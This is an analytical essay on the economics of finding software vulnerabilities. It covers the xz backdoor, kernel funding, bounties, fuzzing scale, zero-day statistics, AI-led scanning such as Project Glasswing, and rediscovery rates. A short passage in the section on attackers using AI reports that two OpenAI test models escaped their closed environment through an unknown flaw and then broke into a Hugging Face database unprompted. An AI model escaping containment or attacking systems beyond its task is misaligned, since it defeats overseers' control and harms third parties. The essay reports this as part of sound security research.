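That report appeared on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first infected release. By then the new versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux. Raymond's rule fits this kind of discovery well, because a person with unusual tools ran into a fault while using the program and could trace the cause because the system was open. Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, accepts that luck played a large part but also credits a community whose members can investigate strange behaviour. Another developer's proposal might also have stopped the attack. On 29 February, as part of a general tidying-up, that developer had proposed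 removing the link through which ssh loaded XZ.

Cox blames lack of funding as much as any technical detail, because a maintainer with no time welcomes free help. Cox estimates that two years of a skilled engineer's work and the exploit would probably have cost the attacker less than about $2 million, for access that might have been worth billions. In Varian's terms, the attacker had an extremely low ratio of cost to benefit (d/w) and faced only one volunteer.

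Corbet doubts that money alone would have prevented the xz backdoor, because paid and rested maintainers also welcome help from strangers, and a patient attacker could earn the trust of many projects. That seems right about the method, but the pressure campaign depended on a real backlog, and a second maintainer whom Collin already trusted would have made "Jigar Kumar" much less persuasive. Attackers can also choose among thousands of libraries, so this part of security depends on the weakest link. Collin opened a donation account in January 2025, nearly ten months after the discovery.

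### People who contribute for their own reasons

If everyone behaved like the users in Varian's example, Linux would have one contributor. The site LWN counted changes to version 6.19 of the kernel, released early in 2026, and identified 227 employers behind them. Its list of the most active includes these:

| Source of the changes | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% |
| Google | 7.7% |
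| Red Hat | 5.8% |
| Renesas Electronics | 5.2% |
| AMD | 4.3% |
| Microsoft | 3.0% |
| Developers with no employer | 3.9% |
| Developers whose employer is unknown | 9.8% |

Even if every developer in the last row were a volunteer, volunteers would have made less than 14% of the changes. In 2015–2016, ten companies already accounted for nearly 57% of the changes, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel*. The number of contributors is also growing. Version 7.2, released on 16 August 2026, had a record 2,652 developers, according to BayLibre (2026), a software firm that contributed 199 of the release's 16,418 changes.

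These firms have private reasons to contribute. Intel and AMD sell processors and need Linux to run well on them. Individuals may enjoy the work, learn from it or want the credit. Marquess wrote that OpenSSL's developers worked out of pride in their craft and a sense of responsibility, not for money or fame.

The model can include such rewards by subtracting them from c. If the private reward covers 90% of the cost of checking Picload, v/c rises from 10 to 100 and the chance of failure falls from 10% to 1%. If it covers the whole cost, the person keeps checking no matter how much others do, and the total amount of checking grows with the number of such people. This is the assumption behind Raymond's crowd of volunteers. Park and Park's game has no free riding for a similar reason, since whoever finds a vulnerability personally gets the credit or the money.

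So the argument depends on which jobs carry private rewards. A chip maker benefits directly from a driver for its own product but gains little from reviewing a competitor's. The LWN figures count changes, most of which don't show how carefully anyone checked them, and very few people can end up doing the reviewing. One developer, Charles Keepax, reviewed 310 changes, mostly to sound drivers, in the 70 days it took to produce version 6.19.

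The maintainers of the kernel's networking code have begun to measure the imbalance. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, publishes a score that compares how much each participant reviews other people's code with how much code they submit for review. A firm can rank high among contributors and still rely on others to check its work. Some of these reviewers work in their spare hours. LWN's *Creating a healthy kernel subsystem community* quotes a maintainer, De Goede, who had about one day a week for part of the kernel, generally enough for the most urgent things.

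## How many people and machines search on each side

The race formula depends on two discovery rates, A and D, and nobody has measured either. The public figures cover what is easier to count: how much companies pay for reports, how many machines run fuzzers, and how many vulnerabilities attackers have been caught using.

### Bounties, audits and fuzzing machines

Google paid bug hunters more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to Pesoli. That would employ 85 full-time searchers at $200,000 a year each. The real effort is larger because hunters also spend many unpaid hours finding nothing. Auditors are even harder to count. The $100,000 price of an audit that might have caught Heartbleed would pay one searcher at the same rate for half a year.

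Machines do much of the routine searching. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, runs fuzzers on open-source projects around the clock. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, reported that Google had fuzzed its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google.

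### Zero-days in real attacks

The nearest thing to a count of attackers searching for vulnerabilities is the number of zero-days found in real attacks, which Google's threat analysts publish every year. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) includes any vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public, even if the maintainer already knew of it.

| Zero-days exploited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
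|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| By espionage groups linked to China | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| By groups seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| In mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |

Google could identify who was behind only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that commercial spyware vendors certainly or probably used 18 of those 42. These companies sell finished attacks, so their customers don't need the skill to find vulnerabilities themselves.

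The count covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Routers and firewalls rarely run software that would detect an intruder, so Charrier and colleagues think their figure of 14 for these devices is too low. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the total, which could mean they have become harder to attack or attackers have become better at hiding. A single attack on a phone may use three or more vulnerabilities, which raises the count without adding an attacker.

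Figures for 2026 use looser definitions. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), lists 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of the year. For 23.4% of them, or about 116, that evidence dated from the day of the public announcement or earlier, compared with 28.9% in 2025. Some of those already had patches, so they aren't all zero-days. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several catalogues, shows 674 vulnerabilities for the first eight months, but it dates each by its listing, not by the first attack.

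The two kinds of count also cover different targets. The zero-days Google counted mostly affect products from large technology companies and security vendors. A third of the 495 vulnerabilities Garrity counted were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plugins, so attackers also pay attention to small pieces of shared code.

Exploit prices give another hint about how many people search on the attackers' side. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. At those prices, Google's 2025 bounty budget would have bought about three iPhone attacks. This comparison makes the attackers' side look stronger than it is, because Crowdfense was buying exclusive, reliable attacks, while a bounty buys a report. Pesoli says prices rose as phones and browsers became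 harder to break, which suggests that few people could still do the work. But a price list doesn't show how many sales took place.

Many attackers never search for vulnerabilities. Among the intrusions with a known starting point that the security firm Mandiant investigated for its 2025 report, 33% began with an exploit and 16% with stolen passwords. An exploit for an old, published vulnerability works against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

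### Why numbers are not effort

Even a perfect count of people and machines would not reliably predict what they find. Böhme and Falk tested this with two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer four times on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, for six hours each time, and 20 times on each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. They ran AFL for at least 96 hours on six more programs. They removed the sample inputs that come with the OSS-Fuzz programs because fuzzers that started from them stopped finding anything new almost immediately.

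The study estimated the effect of adding machines by dividing the times from its single-machine runs by the number of machines, since twice as many machines can try twice as many inputs a minute. A crash after six hours on one machine counts as a crash after 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and waste no effort, so finding the same crashes with several machines would take more machine time in practice.

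Adding machines greatly sped up finding the same bugs but did much less to find new ones. On these assumptions, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in almost six hours. But in a fixed amount of time, each doubling of the machines added only about the same number of new bugs as the last, so a defender would have to keep doubling them to keep adding new bugs at that rate. For some programs, the gains were even smaller. In 45 minutes, 64 machines reached no more of the code in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, than eight did.

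This happens because bugs vary widely in how hard they are to find, and that variation underlies Anderson's K/t formula. Once a fuzzer has found the bugs that one random input in a million triggers, extra machines add little until they can reach the ones that take a billion tries. Under the formula, each doubling of the total search finds K × ln 2 new bugs, or about seven if K is 10.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines no longer find new bugs, and that it rents 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. They estimate that an attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most five more, and that an attacker with five million would have at most a 15% chance of finding one. The 15% looks too low. Five bugs for a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 per doubling, so an attacker with twice as many machines as Google would have about an even chance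 of finding at least one.

By the same arithmetic, the ratio of attackers to defenders matters less than the race for a single vulnerability suggests. When K is 10, the formula for a whole program, K × ln(1 + A/D), implies that attackers hold about one zero-day if they search a tenth as hard as defenders, seven if they search equally hard, and 24 if they search ten times as hard.

AI searchers avoid part of this rising effort. An agent can read the code instead of waiting for a random input to trigger the mistake, so it may easily spot a flaw that a fuzzer would need a trillion tries to hit. A new kind of searcher can therefore find many vulnerabilities in code that has been fuzzed for years. Repeated runs of the same model gain less because they tend to look in the same places, which is why Carlini and colleagues sent each agent to a different file. Some of the biggest jumps have come with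 better models. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed over ten times as many Firefox vulnerabilities as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model. Each new model probably makes vulnerabilities easier to find at first, and then the effort needed to find more rises again. Running one model on one program with ten and then a hundred times the budget would test this.

### What an AI scan finds and what it costs

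An AI scan starts with suspicions, and most of the work lies in finding out which are real. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that first flags suspicious code, then tries to build an input that triggers each flaw, and finally tries to prove that an attacker could exploit it. A scan of 50 widely used projects, with 136 million lines of code between them, went like this:

| Stage | Number left |
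|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 17,574 |
| Suspicions with an input that triggers the flaw | 1,212 |
| Accepted proofs that an attacker could exploit it | 510 |
| Chosen for human review and private reporting | 100 |

The results included flaws in OpenSSL and in the operating system FreeBSD. Only 3% of the suspicions reached the third stage, and the team had time to review no more than a fifth of those by hand.

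Pesoli proposes a cost per confirmed finding that takes this into account:

(cost of generating suspicions + cost of checking them) / number that prove genuine

Suppose Picload's maintainers run a model 200 times, and each run reads two million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) and writes 100,000. At Pesoli's listed prices for Claude Opus 4.6, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, each run costs $12.50 and the whole scan costs $2,500. If the scan reports 40 suspected vulnerabilities and an expert paid $100 an hour spends three hours checking each, the checking costs another $12,000. If ten of the 40 are genuine, the total comes to $1,450 per genuine vulnerability. A model ten times cheaper would reduce that only to $1,225, whereas a model that found the same ten with half as many false alarms would reduce it to $1,000.

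Published costs usually cover only the machine's share of the work. In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems searched open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in the code. The systems found 54 of these and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities. Because the organisers chose the programs and knew about most of the vulnerabilities in advance, Lbath and colleagues treat results on planted vulnerabilities as benchmark evidence, not evidence from real software.

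In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a database library that runs on most phones. The developers fixed it before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on the operating system OpenBSD, for a total of $20,000, and found an old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code. The average run cost $20, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of such a discovery is closer to the total for all the runs, divided among everything they found.

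### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but judged it unwise to release the model widely. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. After a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

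Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity and looked for an existing fix before anyone wrote to the maintainer. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but rated only 1,094 high or critical. If the rest of the 6,202 hold up at the same rate, the scan found almost 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

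The 90.6% is a strong result for a machine working unaided, but it covers only the reports that the model itself rated most serious. Anthropic sells the model and published the figures, and outsiders can check few of them. Garrity found that only 126 of the 23,000 findings had become published vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic's public ledger of them had not grown since its launch. Garrity concluded that AI discovery had been overhyped, but slow publication is weak evidence for that. A vulnerability normally stays private until a fix exists, and maintainers were already short of time to write fixes.

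In June Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that people reported severe bugs more than a decade old several times as often as before.

### Who gains from cheaper searching

If AI makes attackers and defenders both ten times faster, the defenders' chance of finding a vulnerability first, D/(A + D), stays the same, but the exposure window with no delay, A/(D(A + D)), shrinks tenfold. The next table applies these formulas to the earlier example of 500 attackers and 500 equally skilled defenders.

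| Response time | Mean window before | Mean window after | Users safe throughout, before | Users safe throughout, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 2 days | 50% | 50% |
| 7 days | 23.8 days | 7.3 days | 42% | 9% |
| 30 days | 39.4 days | 30.0 days | 24% | 0.03% |

With a 30-day response time, faster searching shortens the average window by about nine days, but almost nobody escapes an attack because attackers now find nearly every vulnerability while users wait. Faster searching helps more when a project makes repairs quickly.

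People who expect defenders to gain say the two sides won't speed up equally. Glasswing gave defenders the best model for finding vulnerabilities first, which Anthropic calls "an asymmetric advantage". By Anderson's formula, if K is 10 and defenders use this head start to do ten times as much searching as everyone had done before, they find about 24 vulnerabilities. Once maintainers have fixed those, an attacker's chance of finding a new one per hour falls to an eleventh of what it was. The benefit lasts after attackers get the same model, but it depends on the fixes, and by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported.

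Defenders can also scan code before they release it, as Google did with SQLite. A closed-source company can do this without attackers seeing the code. An open project's unreleased code is usually public, so attackers can scan it too, but few users are running it yet.

Garrity sees a defenders' advantage in the exploitation records as well. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI tools helped find, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. But these were all reported vulnerabilities, and an attacker who finds one with AI doesn't credit the tool, so the figure is weak evidence of what attackers are finding.

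In *The End of Security Through Obscurity*, an essay summarised by Sistany, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala explains why cheap searching could favour attackers. He argues that most software never had much technical protection. A small number of experts spent their time on the most profitable targets, and everything else was safe because it wasn't worth their trouble. For example, a criminal would not pay $15,000 for a month of an expert's time to find a flaw worth $3,000 in an obscure program, but would have a reason to run a scan that costs $1,000.

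The assumption that both sides speed up equally doesn't fit that program, because hardly anybody was searching it before. Suppose attackers had a one in 10,000 chance per day of finding a given flaw in it and defenders had a one in 1,000 chance. If defenders fixed the flaw as soon as they found it, they would find it first 91% of the time, and the mean window would be 91 days. If attackers began to scan the program and became 100 times faster while its users still left the searching to others, defenders would find the flaw first 9% of the time, and the mean window would grow to 909 days. If defenders also became 100 times faster, they would again find it first 91% of the time, and the mean window would be less than a day.

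Cheaper searching makes it more likely that some user will pay for the scan. Cutting the cost of checking Picload tenfold would have the same effect as the private reward that covered 90% of that cost in the free-rider example. Chlipala also expects developers to scan their own code and, preferably, to write proofs that rule out a whole type of mistake. Chlipala leaves the problem of old systems and untrained teams for later. Sistany thinks this problem matters most, because attackers can scan old software immediately, while rebuilding it will take about a decade.

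Defenders can't count on keeping the best AI models to themselves. Lbath and colleagues found that, within months, open-weight models matched the autonomy of the leading laboratories' systems in finding and confirming vulnerabilities. AI companies can watch for criminals among their customers, but Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that this monitoring matters less as people run strong models on their own machines. It also predicts that attackers will concentrate on open-source libraries.

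Attackers have begun to use AI to search for vulnerabilities. In May 2026 The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that a criminal group had used an AI model to find a logic flaw that ordinary scanners miss. Google warned the vendor and stopped a planned mass attack. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, running with some safeguards off for a test, had exploited an unknown flaw to leave their closed environment. They then broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack anything. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November Google was seeing state-backed hackers and criminals adopt groups of cooperating AI agents, and that one of these groups turned flaws into working attacks by itself.

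Exploitation counts had not yet jumped by mid-2026. Garrity found about 200 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, compared with 194 and 196 in the two previous years' figures, although the number of published vulnerabilities had risen by 45% in six months. Attackers may already have had all the vulnerabilities they could use, so finding more would change little. They may also be saving their AI discoveries for later. A count of known attacks isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

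## Do vulnerabilities run out, and do both sides find the same ones?

Fixing a vulnerability hinders attackers only if they would otherwise have found it. In Geer's example, a defender and an attacker who both search a program thoroughly will keep finding the same vulnerabilities if it has six, but will hardly ever find the same ones if it has 6,000. The number of vulnerabilities therefore affects both how soon they run out and how often the two sides find the same ones, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

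### Estimating the pool from the overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marks in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for vulnerabilities. Suppose two independent searchers find n1 and n2 vulnerabilities in a program that has N of them, and m are on both lists. The first searcher has found a share n1/N of the pool, so about the same share of the second list should match. That gives

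N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

If defenders find 100 vulnerabilities and attackers find 20, with one in common, there are about 2,000 in total. Fixing the defenders' 100 removes about 5% of the total and leaves the attackers with 19 of their 20.

A single match is weak evidence of the pool's size. Even if the pool were exactly 2,000, lists of these lengths would have no match 36% of the time and two or more matches 26% of the time. Two matches would have suggested a pool of 1,000, and with no matches the estimate would have had no upper limit.

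Searchers are also seldom independent. They run the same fuzzers and start with the code that looks easiest to break, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate comes out too low. Suppose a program has 2,000 vulnerabilities, 200 of them easy to find, and two teams each find 30% of the easy ones and 1% of the rest. Each team's list has 78 entries, about 18 of which are also on the other list, so the formula gives a total of about 340. The estimate mostly reflects the vulnerabilities within these teams' reach. That may be more useful for judging what similar attackers will find, but it leaves out the other 1,660 or so, some of which a new kind of searcher could find.

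The error can also go the other way. If one team studies only image formats and the other only network code, they will never find the same vulnerability, however few there are.

### Old code and new code in OpenBSD

Rescorla found no clear sign that vulnerabilities were running out, but the dates in his data were unreliable. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this more carefully by following the operating system OpenBSD through fifteen versions, from May 1998 to November 2005. They combined the project's own security notices with four public databases, then searched the source code's history to find when each mistake was introduced and when it was fixed. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If vulnerabilities weren't running out there, they probably weren't running out in less careful projects.

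They found 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 were already in version 2.3, the first they studied. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. But the decline was slow. Half of the 87 took more than 2.6 years to be found, and the true median must be longer because some old vulnerabilities were still undiscovered when the study ended.

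Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models on the old vulnerabilities, and one fitted well. In that model, reports slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42. The model follows Anderson's K/t formula, as if people had already been searching for nearly seven years when the study began. At the same pace of searching, the rate would take about another 14 years to halve again.

The model also implied that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, leaving about 42. That estimate is less reliable than the downward trend, because a logarithmic curve grows without limit, so there is no fixed total to take a percentage of.

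The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded how many people were searching or how hard. Fewer reports could mean that fewer vulnerabilities remained or that people searched less. Ozment and Schechter also had to count some bundles of fixes as one vulnerability, which may exaggerate how quickly vulnerabilities ran out.

New code refilled part of the pool. Their counts, grouped by the version in which the repair came, show how much:

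| Versions | In code from version 2.3 | In newer code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 3.0 | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| 3.1 to 3.7 | 29 | 31 | 60 |

Repairs to the old code halved, but total repairs fell by only a quarter. In the four years after each release, people found about 6.2 vulnerabilities per million lines in the code added by versions 2.4 to 3.0, compared with 5.8 in the original code. The code added by version 2.4, which included OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, had 21 per million. Security code may contain more mistakes, or more people may look for them.

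Later work gives similar results. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, but their newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vulnerabilities in open-source projects last about four years on average, from about two years in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, to about seven in OpenSSL.

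Counts of repairs are hard to interpret without a measure of effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for falling repair rates in three open-source projects. In two of them, Mozilla and the web server Tomcat, the number of people repairing vulnerabilities rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. Some repairs are also incomplete; Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

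### The sweep of 2026

In spring 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities, which it credited to a search led by Claude Mythos Preview. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists similar jumps elsewhere at about the same time, including Chrome, which went from 30 fixes to 127, and Apple, which went from 20 to at least 52. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted 1,119 vulnerabilities of every severity in Firefox's long-support releases from 2012 to 2016, or about 224 a year. The 2026 search found more than a year's worth at that rate, in a program that people had fuzzed and paid outsiders to examine for many years.

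The Firefox result doesn't refute the OpenBSD study, since a new kind of searcher can find vulnerabilities that earlier ones missed. Finding many vulnerabilities also doesn't show that the supply is unlimited. A second search by the same model, after Mozilla had installed the repairs, would be better evidence. If that search found 20 vulnerabilities, the first would have found most of those the model could detect. If it found another 250, either Firefox would have many more vulnerabilities than the first result suggested, or repeated runs would be searching different parts of the code.

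Public records don't yet show that vulnerabilities are running out. The rise in disclosures that Lbath and colleagues measured was continuing in October 2026. Where the age of the code is known, people reported severe vulnerabilities at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. AI may not account for all of these increases. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the year's records name an AI system as the finder, although many finders probably don't mention the tools they used.

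The age of vulnerabilities when they are reported may show when they are running out. A sweep of old code should first turn up many old mistakes, as it has. Once those are gone, most discoveries should be in recent code, so the typical age should fall. Some practitioners expect the surge to end this way. Lbath and colleagues report that others argue that fixing software one bug at a time never catches up.

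The program curl, which transfers data over the internet and has many billions of installations, may be closer to running out of vulnerabilities. Stenberg, its lead developer, calls it one of the most widely examined programs in the world. AI tools have brought its maintainers a large and steady flow of good reports of existing mistakes in the code. But the newly found vulnerabilities tend to be less serious, and Stenberg thinks the flow of reports will probably slow eventually.

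Elsewhere, severity has risen instead. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of all new vulnerabilities rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. They also found a rise within the same types of vulnerability and among ratings from the same organisations. A plausible explanation is that years of audits and fuzzing had already removed the worst mistakes from curl, while less popular software had never had that attention. That would fit Errata Security's view that intensive work can clean up a particular program but not all the world's software. Severity ratings are imperfect, though, because raters have to judge how an attacker might use a vulnerability.

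### A program with infinitely many vulnerabilities

*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) tries to settle by proof whether vulnerabilities run out. It presents a 622-line program, the Vulnerability Factory, that starts with 11 common vulnerabilities. Each time the program runs, it writes and compiles a new module with five more, then adds one to a counter so that the next module is slightly different. In one of the five, for example, the memory set aside for some text is a byte longer than in the previous module.

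After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, so the total grows without limit as k increases. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos count them as separate because each module is its own component and can be repaired without changing the others. The public catalogue that assigns reference numbers to vulnerabilities also treats flaws in separate components as separate. They conclude that because one program can produce infinitely many vulnerabilities, the set of all software vulnerabilities is infinite and no finite database can list them all.

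The proof is sound under those definitions. But the Factory has infinitely many vulnerabilities because it writes new code forever, whereas Picload stays the same length until a programmer changes it. Under the rule that each vulnerability must be separately fixable, a program of fixed length can have only a finite number of them. Even in the Factory, deleting the few lines that write new modules would stop new vulnerabilities from being added. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos acknowledge that people may still be able to find and fix every vulnerability in a particular well-made program.

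They also say that their result resolves the debate over whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. But it doesn't answer Geer's question of whether one more repair makes attackers' work noticeably harder. A vulnerability in a module that nobody installs adds to the count but gives attackers nothing to break into. The total is also a poor measure of danger. By their own figures, the American government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited had 1,484 entries by the end of 2025, less than 0.75% of all those published.

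### How often two searchers find the same one

Researchers have measured rediscovery mainly by looking for vulnerabilities that two people reported to the same company, or by checking how much of a secret collection of vulnerabilities has since become public.

Ozment used the first method on Microsoft's bulletins, and checked the finders' announcements or wrote to them to confirm that they had worked independently. He found a rediscovery rate of 7.7% overall, and between 6.6% and 8.5% in each of the three years. For half of the 14 rediscovered vulnerabilities, more than 100 days passed between the first known report and the patch, and the longest gap was 758 days. Ozment thought patches usually took less than three months, so a second finder had more time than usual to find these vulnerabilities.

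Ozment suggested several reasons why different people find the same vulnerabilities. They use similar tools, and the security-critical part of a product may be small. When somebody describes a new type of mistake or a promising new target, others look for more. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries, the kind of code that Picload represents. The most obvious flaws in a new product are also likely to be found more than once.

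Herr and colleagues applied the same method to 2,679 vulnerabilities in four open-source programs. They counted only vulnerabilities rated high or critical, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones. A vulnerability counted as rediscovered if two different parties, one of which could be the company itself, reported it before the patch came out. Their first version, published in July 2017, overstated the rates for Chrome and Firefox because it included duplicates generated by Google's own fuzzing system and repeat reports from the same person. They checked the records by hand and published lower figures in October.

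*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses data that outsiders rarely see. A private research group, using a pseudonym, gave Ablon and Bogart details of 207 exploits that it had collected from 2002 to 2016 and kept secret. Ablon explained in a talk with the same title that they divided the 14 years into equal periods. For each period, they calculated the share of the group's collection that had become public by the end, then removed those exploits before moving to the next period. The rate they reported is the median of these shares.

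| Study | Vulnerabilities | Time allowed | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Until the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | Until the patch | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 472 in Firefox | Until the patch | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | Until the patch | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 in OpenSSL | Until the patch | 3.5% |
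| Ablon | 207 secret exploits | 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon | 207 secret exploits | One year | 5.7% |
| Ablon | 207 secret exploits | 14 years | 40% |

The gap is wider than it looks, because the public hunters had less time. In Chrome, 6.9% of the vulnerabilities were reported again within a month, about eight times the share of the secret collection that became public in 90 days. The gap most likely exists because the two studies covered different kinds of vulnerability. Bounty hunters search the same few popular programs with similar tools, alongside the company's own fuzzers. Professionals who sell or keep exploits want vulnerabilities that will last, so they have a reason to look where others don't.

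The methods also miss different things. Herr and colleagues' count of repeat reports stops once a patch is out, because people then have little reason to report the same flaw again. They think their figures are underestimates. The OpenSSL figure is especially doubtful because it rests on only two cases. Heartbleed isn't one of them, since OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta. Someone connected with the project also told them that open-source projects might patch within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report.

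Ablon and Bogart's 5.7% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a vulnerability becomes public if somebody keeps it for a whole year. They fitted an exponential curve to estimate that an exploit in the collection stays secret for 6.9 years on average, which implies that about 13% become public each year. Part of the difference probably arises because the collection at the end of any year includes exploits that the group acquired only weeks before. Lifetimes also varied widely, with a quarter of the exploits lasting less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

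The collection included 123 exploits for closed-source programs and 74 for open-source ones. If secrecy makes vulnerabilities harder to find, as Anderson assumes with his λ, those in closed programs should last longer. Ablon and Bogart found no significant difference, but Ablon thinks the data were probably too limited to detect one.

Herr and colleagues' figures can also be used to test the overlap formula. Hunters reported about 19 serious Chrome vulnerabilities a month. If all Chrome's vulnerabilities had been equally easy to find, a 6.9% chance of rediscovery within a month would imply a pool of about 270. Yet hunters reported 1,798 over the whole period, nearly seven times as many. New code must have added some, but correlated searching would also produce this result, with several people finding the easy vulnerabilities while many harder ones remain. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company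 that runs bounty programmes, fit this too. Its hunters rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe vulnerabilities, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two grades of severity.

### When everyone runs the same model

AI tools make searches more alike. Stenberg lists duplicates among the problems with the new reports and attributes them to more than one person running the same tools. In another case from 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security independently flagged code corresponding to four of the six vulnerabilities that the maintainer of dnsmasq, a small network program, fixed in a single release. That overlap is far higher than in any of the earlier studies, although it covers only one release of one program.

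Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in Picload in 30% of its runs. If ten attackers each run it once, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them finds the flaw. For a flaw that the model finds once in 1,000 runs, the chance is only 1%. When defenders and attackers use the same models, both will therefore soon know about the vulnerabilities those models find easily, while the ones the models rarely or never find may pose no more risk than before.

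For the first group, the old reason for keeping a report private is weaker. Lbath and colleagues point out that coordinated disclosure presumes a second person is unlikely to find the vulnerability before the maintainer fixes it. A maintainer who receives the same report from three strangers in a week should assume that an attacker has found it too.

Duplicate reports can also help maintainers estimate how many vulnerabilities are left to find. If two people search curl with different tools and nearly all their finds match, few vulnerabilities remain that those tools could find. If both used the same model, the matches show only that the model is consistent. To apply the overlap formula, a maintainer would therefore need to know which tools each person used.

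### Publishing and keeping secrets

Rescorla's comparison turned on p, the chance that attackers would find a vulnerability that a defender had kept quiet about. Publishing reduces the damage only if private exploitation would do at least (1 − p)/p times as much harm as the attacks that follow publication. The studies give these results:

| Evidence | p | How many times as harmful private exploitation must be |
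|---|---|---|
| Secret exploits, 90 days | 0.87% | 114 |
| Secret exploits, one year | 5.7% | 17 |
| All four programs in Herr and colleagues' data | 12.7% | 6.9 |
| Android | 21.9% | 3.6 |
| Secret exploits, 14 years | 40% | 1.5 |

The short-term figures are consistent with Rescorla's doubts about routine bug hunting. Those doubts are much weaker over the life of the software, which is the period that matters if the alternative to publishing a vulnerability is never disclosing it. At the two-thirds overlap in dnsmasq, publishing would be worthwhile even if private attacks did only half as much harm as public ones.

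None of the studies measured p, because none had a list of what attackers had found. Ozment compared what different defenders found, as did Herr and colleagues, while Ablon and Bogart compared a secret collection of vulnerabilities with public knowledge. Attackers are only some of the people searching, which would make p lower than these figures. But attackers who stay silent never appear in the records, so some vulnerabilities that seem to have one finder have two.

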